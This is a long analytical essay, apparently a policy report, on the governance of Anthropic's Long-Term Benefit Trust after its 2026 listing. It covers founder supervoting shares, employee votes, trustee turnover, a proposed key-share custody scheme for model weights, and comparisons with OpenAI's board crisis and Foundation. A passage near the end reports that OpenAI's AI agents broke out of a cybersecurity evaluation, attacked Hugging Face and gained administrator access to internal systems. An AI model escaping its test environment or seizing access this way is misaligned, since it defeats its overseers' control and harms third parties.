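The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the founders' extra votes were meant to help insulate the company's leaders from pressure by outside shareholders. According to a passage of the registration statement that Lichtenberg quotes, Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any ...". Investors can still sell their shares or decline to buy more.

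How much that matters depends on how soon Anthropic needs new money. Mowshowitz put its cash at $131 billion before the listing, and Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. Together that is nearly $250 billion, against about $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic could therefore do without new money for a while if it offended investors. But its long-term commitments come to roughly $900 billion, and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. Unless revenue grows very quickly, the company will have to borrow or sell more stock.

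Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the stock less because a public benefit corporation has to balance their interests against other people's. A trust that could keep a finished model locked up would give them another reason to value it less. The shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, above the offer price of $83, but investors had not yet seen the trustees refuse something when refusing would cost a lot of money. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicted that the company would spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it burned billions of dollars.

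Companies with no vote can apply more specific pressure through contracts. Rijo reports that Google could tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Zinner reports that Anthropic still had not drawn $10 billion of Google's financing after the listing. If a withheld key share delayed a model for several months, Anthropic might miss a target and lose money it had counted on. Broadcom supplies equipment, has offered to finance some of the payments for it, and owns stock. Suppliers have rights over when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it does not pay rent. Zinner cautions that the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

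The trustees would not lose money themselves, because they have no financial interest in Anthropic. But their purpose covers the company's pursuit of profit as well as its mission, so they could not ignore a warning that the company would lose its funding if they refused. Managers would usually give that warning, and the trustees would need their own financial advice to judge whether it was true.

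## Checking how much power founders, managers and employees have over the Trust

Several of the managers who would give that warning are co-founders, who together control most of the general stockholder votes. A key share can restrain insiders only to the extent that its holder is independent of them. The founders had no special share when Morley and colleagues described the Trust in 2023. Anthropic added one for the listing, along with a class of stock for employees, and both affect how far the trustees can go against management.

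### Founder LLC and the Class F share

The co-founders organised Founder LLC to hold the single Class F share. Three of its seven members hold senior posts: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela, who is president and chairs the board; and Tom Brown, the chief compute officer. The other four are Christopher Olah, Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic had asked its stockholders to approve the arrangement, so the founders got their extra votes, which new stock cannot dilute, from the company's existing owners.

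A majority of the members decides how to use the share, so any four of the seven can direct 50.1% of the general stockholder vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). With seven members, a deadlock can occur only if someone abstains or a seat is empty, and the Class F votes then follow the Class A split. If the membership shrank to three, two people could direct the share.

Ben Mann has been at Anthropic since it began in January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, but a footnote in the registration statement excludes him from decisions about the Class F share (quoted in Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). The footnote also excludes him from the document's other references to co-founders. Class E stock is for employees other than co-founders, so Mann presumably votes with the employees.

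Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a repost of a Reuters story, lists the ways a founder can lose a place in the group: quitting, dying, selling too many shares, or being removed for "cause". The limit on selling is loose, since founders can give away 98% of their shares and keep their say, according to Lichtenberg. The rule on quitting may matter more in a dispute over weights, because a founder who resigned in protest at a transfer would give up a vote that might have helped to stop it.

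The Class F share also changed who chooses the three directors the Trust does not elect. Before the listing, according to loops, common stockholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with voting preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital. The founders, with 50.1%, now normally decide all three elections. The board has therefore lost the one seat that belonged to neither the founders nor the Trust and could have been a swing vote between them.

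### How the founders' control could end

The founders' control has no fixed end date. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that the founders may choose to give it up ten years after the listing, which would be in November 2036. Otherwise it ends when too few founders are left. According to Lichtenberg, that means fewer than three of the seven for 90 days, while Ya Libnan's account includes "co-founders or their successors" in the count and mentions a transition period.

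The difference matters because, as Dina reports, each founder can name successors in a ranked, confidential list. If successors count towards the three, the share could outlast all seven founders, and the trustees might then have to refuse a request from people whose names they had never seen. The registration statement's definition of "Continuing Founder", its term for those who direct the share, should settle whether successors count.

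Once the Class F share is gone, the board becomes staggered. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters story, the directors will divide into three groups of similar size and serve three-year terms. A seven-member board would presumably have two groups of two and one of three, with one group up for election each year. Companies once favoured this arrangement as a defence against hostile takeovers, because a buyer with most of the votes still needs at least two elections to win most of the seats.

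A staggered board adds little to this protection while the Trust exists, since the Trust's four seats already keep a buyer from winning a majority. It would matter much more if the Trust had ended. A staggered board could also weaken the trustees, because Delaware law by default lets stockholders remove its directors only for cause. A company can choose a different rule in its certificate, but unless Anthropic's certificate preserves the Trust's right to remove directors without cause, the trustees could no longer dismiss a director over a disagreement about weights.

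Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. That seems right in terms of board seats, because the Trust would still choose four directors and nobody would automatically control the other three. 凤凰网 reports that the Trust would then continue until 85% of ordinary stockholders voted to end it, or until it chose to end with the board's approval. Anthropic has also planned for the Class T stock passing to somebody with no commitment to the mission. The directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions, according to KSL, but only stockholders could sue them for failing to.

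### The director whom employees can keep in place

The Trust has less control over one of its four seats than over the other three. 凤凰网 describes a check that applies when the trustees name this "designated" director, or remove the director without cause, which means without alleging misconduct. It works as follows:

1. The trustees choose somebody for the seat, or decide to remove the person in it.
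2. The board's nominating committee can approve the decision or refuse it.
3. If the committee refuses, the decision goes to a vote of the employees.
4. If the employees side with the committee, they override the Trust's decision on that seat.

Employees evidently vote through their Class E stock, which Anthropic says carries a vote only on "certain limited matters". The procedure may also explain why Anthropic wrote that the Trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, and it complicates the advice that the Trust should fill its empty seat. 凤凰网 still counted one vacancy on the board in late October. If that is the designated seat, the trustees may need the committee or the employees to accept their candidate.

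KSL reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the nominating committee, but doesn't name any other members. Nasdaq, which lists Anthropic's shares, normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations. It exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors, and Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over the board. The Trust's majority therefore allows Anthropic to put its president on a committee that can contest the Trust's choices.

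The trustees may have a remedy, since boards usually appoint their own committees. Unless the certificate or bylaws prevent it, four Class T directors could presumably vote to give the nominating committee a majority independent of management. They would have to do so before a dispute, while the designated director was still willing to vote with them.

凤凰网 gives no figure for the majority that the employees need, and the counting rule could decide the result. Employees who didn't vote would count against the trustees if the trustees needed the support of most of the Class E stock, but would help the Trust if the committee needed that support. The result could also depend on whether each employee has an equal vote and, because managers decide whom to hire, on whether people who joined after the dispute began can vote. The drafters of a custody agreement should check these terms in the certificate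 before relying on the Trust's control of this seat.

Employees are not clear allies of either the trustees or the managers. They know the company's models better than the public does, and some may have joined because of its mission. But managers control their pay and promotions, and employees who own stock could gain from a deal the trustees oppose. In 2023, OpenAI employees helped bring back a chief executive whom the board had dismissed. 凤凰网 notes that Anthropic's arrangement seems to turn that kind of employee power into a formal right.

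### A disputed transfer, step by step

Suppose again that Anthropic's managers want to send their strongest model to a business partner, but the board now has all seven directors. The three whom the founders elected vote for the transfer. Three of the Trust's directors vote against it, but the designated director thinks the partner is safe enough and votes in favour. The motion passes 4 to 3.

The trustees decide to replace the designated director. Voting for the transfer is not misconduct, so the removal is without cause, and the nominating committee can refuse it. Daniela Amodei may well have supported the transfer, and unless she steps aside, she helps decide whether the director whose vote gave it a majority keeps the seat. The committee refuses, and the employees vote. If they support the committee, the director stays and the board still has a majority for the transfer.

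Even if the trustees win the employee vote and remove the director, the board would be split 3 to 3, and the transfer could go ahead if the chief executive can still break ties. To get a fourth vote against it, the trustees have to name a new designated director, and the committee can refuse that choice as well. Unless the rules put the removal and the replacement on one ballot, the trustees may have to win a second employee vote.

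The trustees could try to bypass the committee by alleging cause to remove the director. The director could then go to Delaware's Court of Chancery, which rules on who validly holds a board seat, and a judge would be unlikely to treat an honest vote as misconduct. The trustees can replace their other three directors without the committee's agreement, but those directors already voted against the transfer.

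Explaining the dispute to the employees would also be difficult. To vote sensibly, they would need to know what the model can do and why the trustees distrust the partner, but a message to the whole company might reveal those facts to spies who want the weights. If the company sent only a brief, cautious notice, most employees would have to decide by whom they trusted more, which could favor the managers they work with every day.

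With a key share, the trustees would not have to win this contest before the copy left, because they could withhold the share whoever held the designated seat. Their opponents would then try to get around the custody agreement. The three founder-elected directors and the designated director have four votes between them, which might be enough to cancel the agreement or approve a new key that worked without the Trust's share. The trustees would therefore need a binding contract, or a provision in the certificate, that the board could not change without their consent.

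### Stewards of the mission, or a way round the Trust

In its registration statement, Anthropic described the seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Ya Libnan reports two choices that support the claim. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model particularly powerful for cybersecurity, and decided against making image and video generators so it could use its computing for research and safety. The founders seem willing to give up some revenue, but in both cases they were following their own judgement, so neither choice shows how they would react if trustees overruled them.

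The founders also have far more money at stake than the trustees. At the closing price on 20 November, each founder's Class A shares were worth about $21 billion, and each would still have more than $4 billion in Anthropic stock after the promised gifts to charity. This is a reason to want someone else to hold part of the key, though it does not make the founders bad stewards.

A better defence of the arrangement is that each group limits the others. The employee vote, for example, would stop a compromised Trust from freely changing all four of its directors. Popular AI points out that no single founder holds all the powers in the filing, and Stokel-Walker found that changing the structure requires substantial agreement from several parties. These are useful safeguards for a body that only elects directors.

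Mowshowitz is less reassured, because he reads the registration statement as letting the founders "largely run Anthropic indefinitely" and overrule the Trust with the employees' help. Testing this reading requires keeping ordinary stockholder votes separate from control of the board. Popular AI warns against adding the two together as if they were percentages of the same vote.

On ordinary stockholder matters, where the Trust has no vote, the founders can win anything that needs a simple majority. However, Delaware law generally requires the board to approve a merger or a change to the certificate before stockholders vote on it, so the founders can block these but cannot carry them out alone. Stockholders can usually change bylaws without the board, although a certificate may require a larger majority. Since bylaws typically set out how directors call meetings, the founders might be able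 to delay an emergency meeting that the Class T directors wanted.

The founders have less control over the board. Their share does not count in elections for the Trust's seats, so they cannot elect a majority. Under the procedure that 凤凰网 describes, neither they nor the employees can nominate their own candidate for the designated seat. Together, however, they can stop the Trust from replacing one director. The founders elect three of the seven directors, so keeping that one gives them a majority if the director already agrees with them.

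Mowshowitz's claim about overruling the Trust is therefore right for a dispute like the one over the business partner, but too broad if the designated director sides with the trustees. It would be right in general if Class E stock also let employees help to change or end the Trust. This is possible, since Popular AI describes employees as voting on "specified protections", in the plural. His other claim, that the founders will largely run the company, depends less on votes, because the founders include its top executives and the Trust has no authority over daily management.

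### What the trustees have to learn from managers

Even if nobody could overrule the trustees, they would depend on managers for most of what they knew. Before agreeing to unlock a model, they would have to know what it can do, who will control the machines that receive it, and how well those machines are protected. They would also want to know whether anybody inside the company had objected and how long the decision could wait. Brown is a member of Founder LLC and, as chief compute officer, is presumably among the people best placed to tell them where the weights are and where they are going.

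The trustees' right to request information helps only if they know what to ask for. Managers could answer every question truthfully and still leave out an engineer's warning that the trustees had never heard of. Managers could also send the trustees a request late at night with a deadline the next morning. If the trustees refused because they had too little time to check it, they might look obstructive to the employees, who could later vote on the designated director.

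The Class T directors are a better source. The board has a safety and risk committee, and KSL reports that its two members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Trust appointed both. Delaware law gives directors broad access to a company's records, but they owe the company confidentiality, so a custody agreement should state what they may tell the trustees. Narasimhan also runs Novartis, and a part-time director has to rely on many of the same staff reports that managers would give the Trust.

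Outside testers could give the trustees some information that does not pass through managers. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to accept "embedded evaluators", and an agreement could let these evaluators report directly to the Trust. They would probably know a lot about what a model could do, but much less about the security of the partner's data centre.

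## Assessing how trustees are chosen and how they have acted

Better information would help only if the trustees were willing to act on it when managers disagreed. How trustees get and keep their seats gives some idea of how willing they might be, as does the three-year record of whom they have chosen, whom they have lost and what they have said in public.

### How trustees get and keep their seats

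Anthropic chose the first five trustees in 2023, and the trustees have made every appointment since. Morley and colleagues compared this to how a hospital's directors appoint their own successors, and said the design balances some independence against a close working relationship with the company. The comparison slightly overstates the trustees' power, because a hospital's board normally hires and dismisses the chief executive, whereas the trustees can only choose directors who might do so.

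The trustees must consult the company before they choose a new trustee. They don't need its consent, so they could presumably elect someone the chief executive disliked, but they would then begin a close working relationship with a disagreement. Outsiders cannot tell how much the company's opinion counts, because nobody publishes the names of candidates the trustees considered and rejected. Daniela Amodei publicly welcomed each of the three trustees appointed in 2026, so the company was evidently content with them, but it is not clear from this who suggested them.

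Trustees serve one-year terms, so the Trust can quietly drop a weak trustee, but it could also drop a stubborn one. If a trustee refuses to unlock a model in March and their term ends in June, other trustees who want to avoid another fight with management can decline to renew the term without giving a reason. When only three trustees are in office, two might be enough to do this. A keyholder would be safer with a single longer term, say five years, that can't be renewed.

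Anthropic's announcements do not explain how a trustee can be removed mid-term. Delaware's Court of Chancery can remove a trustee for a serious breach of trust or for unfitness, but the trust agreement may allow quicker ways to do so. Anyone drafting a custody arrangement should check the agreement for who can start a removal, how many votes it takes, and whether refusing a request from management could count as grounds.

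The trustees own no shares in Anthropic, but they are paid. When Anthropic announced in July 2026 that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, was joining the Trust, it added that trustees are "compensated only for their time and service". The announcement does not include the amount or who pays it. The money presumably comes from Anthropic, since the Trust's stock pays no dividends and the Trust may ask the company for resources. A modest fee, fixed in advance, would do little harm to the trustees' independence. A fee that managers could change each year, or that made up a large part of a trustee's income, would be more worrying.

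### Nine trustees in three years

Nine people had served as trustees by late October 2026. The table lists their main work when they joined and what they did after leaving.

| Trustee | Background | Joined | Left | Next post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity | 2023 | In office | |
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive of RAND, a policy research institute; former head of a US intelligence research agency | 2023 | December 2023 | Stayed at RAND |
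| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher; founder of the Alignment Research Center | 2023 | April 2024 | Head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and later a role at OpenAI's foundation |
| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive of Evidence Action, a global development charity | 2023 | January 2026 | Already led Evidence Action; no new post announced |
| Zachary Robinson | Interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US, then chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism | 2023 | January 2026 | Already led the Centre; no new post announced |
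| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | June 2025 | In office | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; former California Supreme Court justice | January 2026 | August 2026 | Chief global affairs officer at Anthropic |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist; former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | In office | |
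| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist and former dean of science | October 2026 | In office | |

The Trust had all five trustees for only a few months. Matheny left in December 2023 because RAND's policy work might conflict with his duties, and by 21 October 2026 the Trust had not had five trustees again. For about 21 of those 34 months it had only three. The longest period with three trustees lasted from Christiano's departure in April 2024 to Fontaine's arrival in June 2025, and there were two more in 2026. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Stubbs filled one of two empty seats. Recruiting suitable people with no stake in the company is probably slow, but a Trust that takes over a year to replace a trustee would need a much faster way to replace a keyholder who died or resigned.

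Turnover has also left the Trust with little institutional memory. Of the original five trustees, only Shah remains. When Stubbs joined, Fontaine had served for 16 months and Bernanke for about three months, while Anthropic's chief executive and president had been there since the company began. If the trustees and managers disagreed about what managers had promised the Trust two years earlier, Shah would be the only trustee who had been serving at the time.

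The trustees' expertise has also shifted. Christiano had spent his career on making AI systems do what people intend, and Matheny had long worked on catastrophic risks from new technology. Robinson was not a safety researcher, but he led an organisation in the effective altruism movement, which has funded much of the research on AI safety. Their successors were known for their work in national security, law, economics and physics. Among them, Cuéllar, who has since left, came closest to working on AI safety when he co-led California's working group on frontier models.

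Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) puts AI safety first among the kinds of expertise trustees are meant to have. When Anthropic filed it, the four trustees were the head of a health charity, a foreign policy expert, an economist and an astrophysicist. None had made a career in AI safety. The current membership therefore supports Mowshowitz's complaint that the Trust looks like a body for good governance.

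The change has some benefits for a keyholder. Many decisions about unlocking weights would depend on who controls a data centre or what a foreign government wants with it. When Anthropic announced Fontaine's appointment, it noted that he had worked at the National Security Council and the State Department and had spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon. Bernanke ran the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, when he had to make large decisions quickly with poor information. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence, and has led large scientific collaborations.

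Christiano, however, could have read an account of a model's dangers and noticed what was missing from it. The current trustees would mostly have to hire someone from outside Anthropic to do that.

### Cuéllar's move to Anthropic

When Cuéllar joined the Trust on 21 January 2026, Anthropic announced that he planned to leave Carnegie in July and return to Stanford University to lead a research centre and a scholarship programme. Instead, after about seven months as a trustee, he left the Trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

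The Stanford plans make it unlikely that Cuéllar became a trustee as a step towards a job at the company. The date when the two sides began to discuss the job matters more, but Kahn does not report it. Cuéllar was a trustee in April, when Vas Narasimhan joined the board as the Trust's appointee, and was one of three existing trustees when the Trust chose Bernanke. If the talks began in late July, they overlapped with little of his work as a trustee. If they began in the spring, a prospective executive was helping to choose the people who would oversee Anthropic's executives. Nothing public suggests that he acted improperly in either case.

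The rule against owning equity does not stop a trustee from hoping for a job that comes with shares, which at Anthropic could be worth a fortune. That hope can influence trustees even if nobody offers them anything, because they know such jobs exist and that the managers who fill them will remember who was difficult. This worry was theoretical before August 2026, but every trustee now knows of a colleague who went to work there.

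How much this matters depends on the person. A Nobel laureate who has already run the Federal Reserve may have no interest in a corporate job, but someone younger, or someone whose other post is about to end, has more reason to stay on good terms with the company. Four of the five trustees who left did not go to Anthropic.

There is a reasonable case for close ties between the Trust and the company. Few people understand both frontier AI and public institutions, so the Trust and the company will want some of the same people. Trustees who know the managers well can ask better questions and may hear about problems sooner. Cuéllar's experience is clearly useful for a job dealing with governments, and an executive who has sat on the Trust might take its concerns more seriously than one who has not.

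These are good reasons to let people with industry knowledge become trustees, but much weaker reasons to let a trustee go straight to the company, because when one did, Anthropic gained an executive and the Trust fell from four members back to three until Stubbs arrived.

A cooling-off rule would make trustees wait before they could take paid work from Anthropic. The delay makes a future job less valuable as a reward, because the trustee has to earn a living in the meantime and the company may no longer need anyone. With a two-year wait, Cuéllar could not have joined Anthropic until August 2028, though he could have gone to Stanford or into government immediately. US law has a similar rule for auditors. An accounting firm generally cannot audit a listed company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on that audit for the firm during the previous year.

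The waiting period would not cover the months before a trustee leaves, so a trustee should have to tell the others as soon as the company raises the possibility of a job, and stop taking part in decisions on the key from that day. The Trust should also change its codes and devices when a trustee leaves, since a later trustee in Cuéllar's position might join the management team knowing how the Trust guards its share.

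Enforcing the rule would be awkward. Anthropic is one of the parties that can go to court to enforce the Trust's terms, but it would hardly sue over its own decision to hire someone, so the rule would need to be in a contract that the remaining trustees could enforce against the company. The rule might also put off some good candidates, especially if the Trust paid too little to make up for the jobs they would have to turn down. A body that only chose directors might reasonably decide against the rule for that reason. For a keyholder, who may have to refuse the chief executive personally, the rule seems worth having.

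Besides offering trustees jobs, a company can give money to their employers. Shah runs a large charity, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund could give it a grant. No source suggests that the charity has received or asked for money from the fund. But a grant could matter as much to a charity's chief executive as a personal fee, so the same rules should cover gifts to a trustee's employer.

### The directors whom the Trust elected

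The trustees' choice of directors is the clearest record of their own decisions. In May 2024 they elected Jay Kreps, who ran the data software company Confluent. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in May 2025, ten months after the Trust's second seat fell due. Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft, joined in February 2026, when the third seat was 15 months overdue. Narasimhan joined two months later.

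Anthropic explicitly credits the Trust with appointing Kreps and Hastings. loops worked out that the Trust must also have appointed Liddell, because the other groups had already filled their seats.

All four have experience running or overseeing large organisations. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, according to Anthropic, so he is used to regulators who can stop a product from reaching the market. This is perhaps the most relevant experience any of the four has for decisions about dangerous models. The trustees did not choose an AI safety researcher or a computer security specialist, either of whom could have helped them judge a request to move weights.

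The delays have no published explanation. For most of that time the Trust had only three members, all with demanding jobs elsewhere, and they may have preferred an empty seat to a poor choice. They may also have seen no urgency because they agreed with the directors already on the board. The trustees went without a board majority for 17 months after they were due to have one.

A slow search for a director is evidence about whether the Trust wants to use its power, since a body worried about what management might do would probably have filled its seats sooner. It is only weak evidence about how fast a trustee would answer the phone.

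### Advice, model releases and public statements

The trustees' advice is much harder to assess than their appointments, because they give it in private. It covers more than safety. Anthropic expected Bernanke to contribute to its economic research, for example. A trustee who works with the researchers will learn a lot about the company, but may find it harder to criticise a project he helped shape.

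Besides commenting on changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, the trustees can reportedly request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewer. This power would be useful to a keyholder because it could provide technical advice that the company's managers had not written.

The scaling policy's most contested change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. The Trust's appointees then held three of the six filled seats on the board. The trustees' advice on the change is not public. They may have opposed it and lost, or accepted the argument that one company stopping alone would only let less careful competitors take the lead. Anthropic still takes roughly that position. Mowshowitz concluded from the registration statement that the company will not slow down unless the rest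 of the industry does too.

In another case, the trustees reportedly encouraged Anthropic to limit the release of Mythos Preview. If so, they took an interest in a particular model and argued for caution, which their formal powers don't require. But the company did limit the release, and its founders have presented that choice as their own. The episode is therefore evidence that trustees and managers can agree on a costly precaution, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the managers had wanted a wide release.

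Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), published in October, gave the trustees a more formal place to comment. In it, the company assesses its own progress under five headings, from solving the technical problems of AI safety to sharing AI's benefits with everyone. The report closes with a two-page commentary from the Trust. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take" the company's claim of progress "on faith".

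Anthropic plans to repeat the report every year, so the trustees could use their two pages to record disagreements and return to them later. The usefulness of that record depends on whether Anthropic can edit the text. Anthropic also decides what the report measures. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that experts say the company has wide leeway in judging whether it benefits society. If the trustees follow the company's headings in their commentary, they may never address a question the headings omit. A custody agreement could let the trustees issue a separate annual statement of how many requests they received and refused, leaving out details that would help a thief.

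Anthropic has also written that the Trust has provided "impartial oversight" of its public benefit mission since early in the company's history. This is the company's assessment of its own overseers, and it would be more convincing with an example of something the trustees had changed.

### Whether the Trust has ever opposed management

According to the Wall Street Journal article published by Bilanz, the Trust has the power to block important decisions, but there is no publicly documented case of the Trust using this power or otherwise stopping or reversing a decision by Anthropic's managers. There is also no public example of the trustees removing a director over a disagreement, or of a trustee resigning in protest.

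The trustees who left spoke well of the company. When Robinson left in January 2026, he wrote that he was glad Anthropic remained "in the hands of leaders who care deeply about its mission", and Bahl praised how seriously those leaders took safety. Both may well have been sincere, but their statements appeared in the company's own announcement, where a departing trustee would be unlikely to air a grievance.

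Stein-Perlman complained in the 2024 essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic sometimes calls the Trust an experiment but mostly cites it as a reason to believe that the company will put safety before profit. More than two years later, nobody has published results that settle whether the Trust justifies that belief.

The lack of public conflict is consistent with either a strong Trust or a weak one. If the Trust is strong, managers may change a plan before proposing it because they expect the trustees to object. Trustees and managers who share a mission will also agree about many things, and sensible people settle most of their remaining differences in private. If the Trust is weak, its members might not raise objections because they expect to be overruled, or they might never hear about the decisions that matter.

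Some invented numbers show how little an observer can learn from this. Suppose a strong Trust had an 80% chance of getting through its first three years without a public conflict, and a weak one had a 95% chance. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely would now put the chance of a strong Trust at:

0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.95) ≈ 46%

Three years of silence would have lowered the estimate by only four percentage points. The empty seats are stronger evidence against the Trust, because a strong Trust that wanted to use its powers would have been much less likely to leave its majority unfilled for 17 months. However, a shortage of good candidates could explain some of the delay.

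A disagreement over an expensive decision would be more informative. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit costs the company money. Until then, smaller events could provide evidence, such as a release that both sides say was delayed on the trustees' advice, or an objection from the trustees published with the managers' reply.

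Holding a key share would produce evidence of how trustees act. Trustees who elect directors can keep their doubts to themselves for years, but key holders would have to answer each request to unlock the weights, and someone could record their answers. If the record showed 50 approvals and no refusals, an independent reviewer could read the requests and judge whether the trustees should have refused any.

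## Comparing other companies controlled by a mission body

Anthropic's trustees have never fought publicly with management, but directors with similar jobs at two other companies have. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, and the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's spent more than four years in open conflict with the company's owner. Both groups of directors lost, even though they had real legal powers and chose their own successors.

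### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it moved its operations into a for-profit company to raise money from Microsoft, but the non-profit's directors kept full control. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) quotes a warning advising investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft came to own 49% of the operating company and committed up to $13 billion. Employees owned part of the rest.

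On the morning of 17 November 2023, the board had six members: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Fried and Reiter reconstruct what followed, mainly from press reports:

- 17 November: Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive and director. Brockman resigned in protest. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft had only a few minutes' notice.
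- 18 and 19 November: Microsoft, the venture capital firm Thrive Capital and OpenAI's senior managers pressed the board to take Altman back. The board refused and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new AI research team.
- 20 November: About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who had helped to remove Altman.
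- 22 November: The board gave in. Altman returned as chief executive, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four remaining directors to stay. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman. One senior manager, Jason Kwon, argued that their duty could not include letting the company die, and a director replied that its destruction might be consistent with the mission. No court had to settle this argument, because it became irrelevant when 700 employees threatened to leave. If they had left, the board would still have controlled OpenAI, but the company could have done very little. Microsoft, whose data centres already ran OpenAI's models, made the threat credible by offering to hire the staff as a group.

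The directors' reasons are still in dispute. In their announcement, they accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Details came out later. Fried and Reiter report that the board learned of ChatGPT's release only afterward, and Gioino reports that former directors testified about Altman misleading them. Fried and Reiter think safety worries also played some part. Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust instead.

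The reason for Altman's dismissal matters because Fried and Reiter treat OpenAI as a case in which guardians achieved the opposite of their mission. Altman stayed, most of the directors who had dismissed him left, and Sutskever and Murati later founded competing companies. If safety was not the main reason, the crisis is weaker evidence about what would happen to trustees who refused to release a particular dangerous model. Employees might be less united against a refusal if the trustees could explain the danger to them.

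### The foundation that now controls OpenAI

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed that its non-profit become an important stockholder but no longer control the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected, and OpenAI agreed to keep the non-profit in control. The attorneys general's conditions appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

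Since October 2025, OpenAI's non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has owned about 26% of the public benefit corporation that runs the business. Microsoft owned 27% at the time of the change, and employees and other investors owned the remaining 47%. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, valued the Foundation's stake at nearly $200 billion in September.

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of stock that lets it appoint and remove every director. Other stockholders can remove directors only with two-thirds of their own votes, and they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation can then choose the replacements. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, merge, or sell material assets.

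On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the stockholders' profits. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but is not one of its directors.

The two states can hold OpenAI to these conditions. For example, the Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, and must pay the reasonable cost of experts hired to review it. The Superior Court in San Francisco hears disputes, and neither side can end the California agreement alone.

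These rules might not cover a transfer of weights. Sending a copy to a partner is not obviously a sale of assets, because OpenAI keeps the original. It may not be a release either, if the partner runs the model privately. The committee has a wider right to approve actions "relating to safety and security", but OpenAI has not published the contract that defines that right.

The committee has used some of its power. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that it had formally requested two model delays and that its requests for more information had caused others. He described no resistance from the company. This is better public evidence of intervention than any about Anthropic's Trust, although nobody has published when the delays happened, how long they lasted or what they cost.

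In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later.

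Halting a release could not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI was still testing the models internally. The committee could have demanded stricter isolation or monitoring, but it is not publicly known whether anyone told it about the earlier warnings. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The California agreement entitles the Foundation to reasonable help from the company's employees, free of charge, and lets the Foundation's board decide what help it needs if the Foundation and the company disagree. A keyholder would need a similar right and would have to use it before an emergency.

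### OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's Trust

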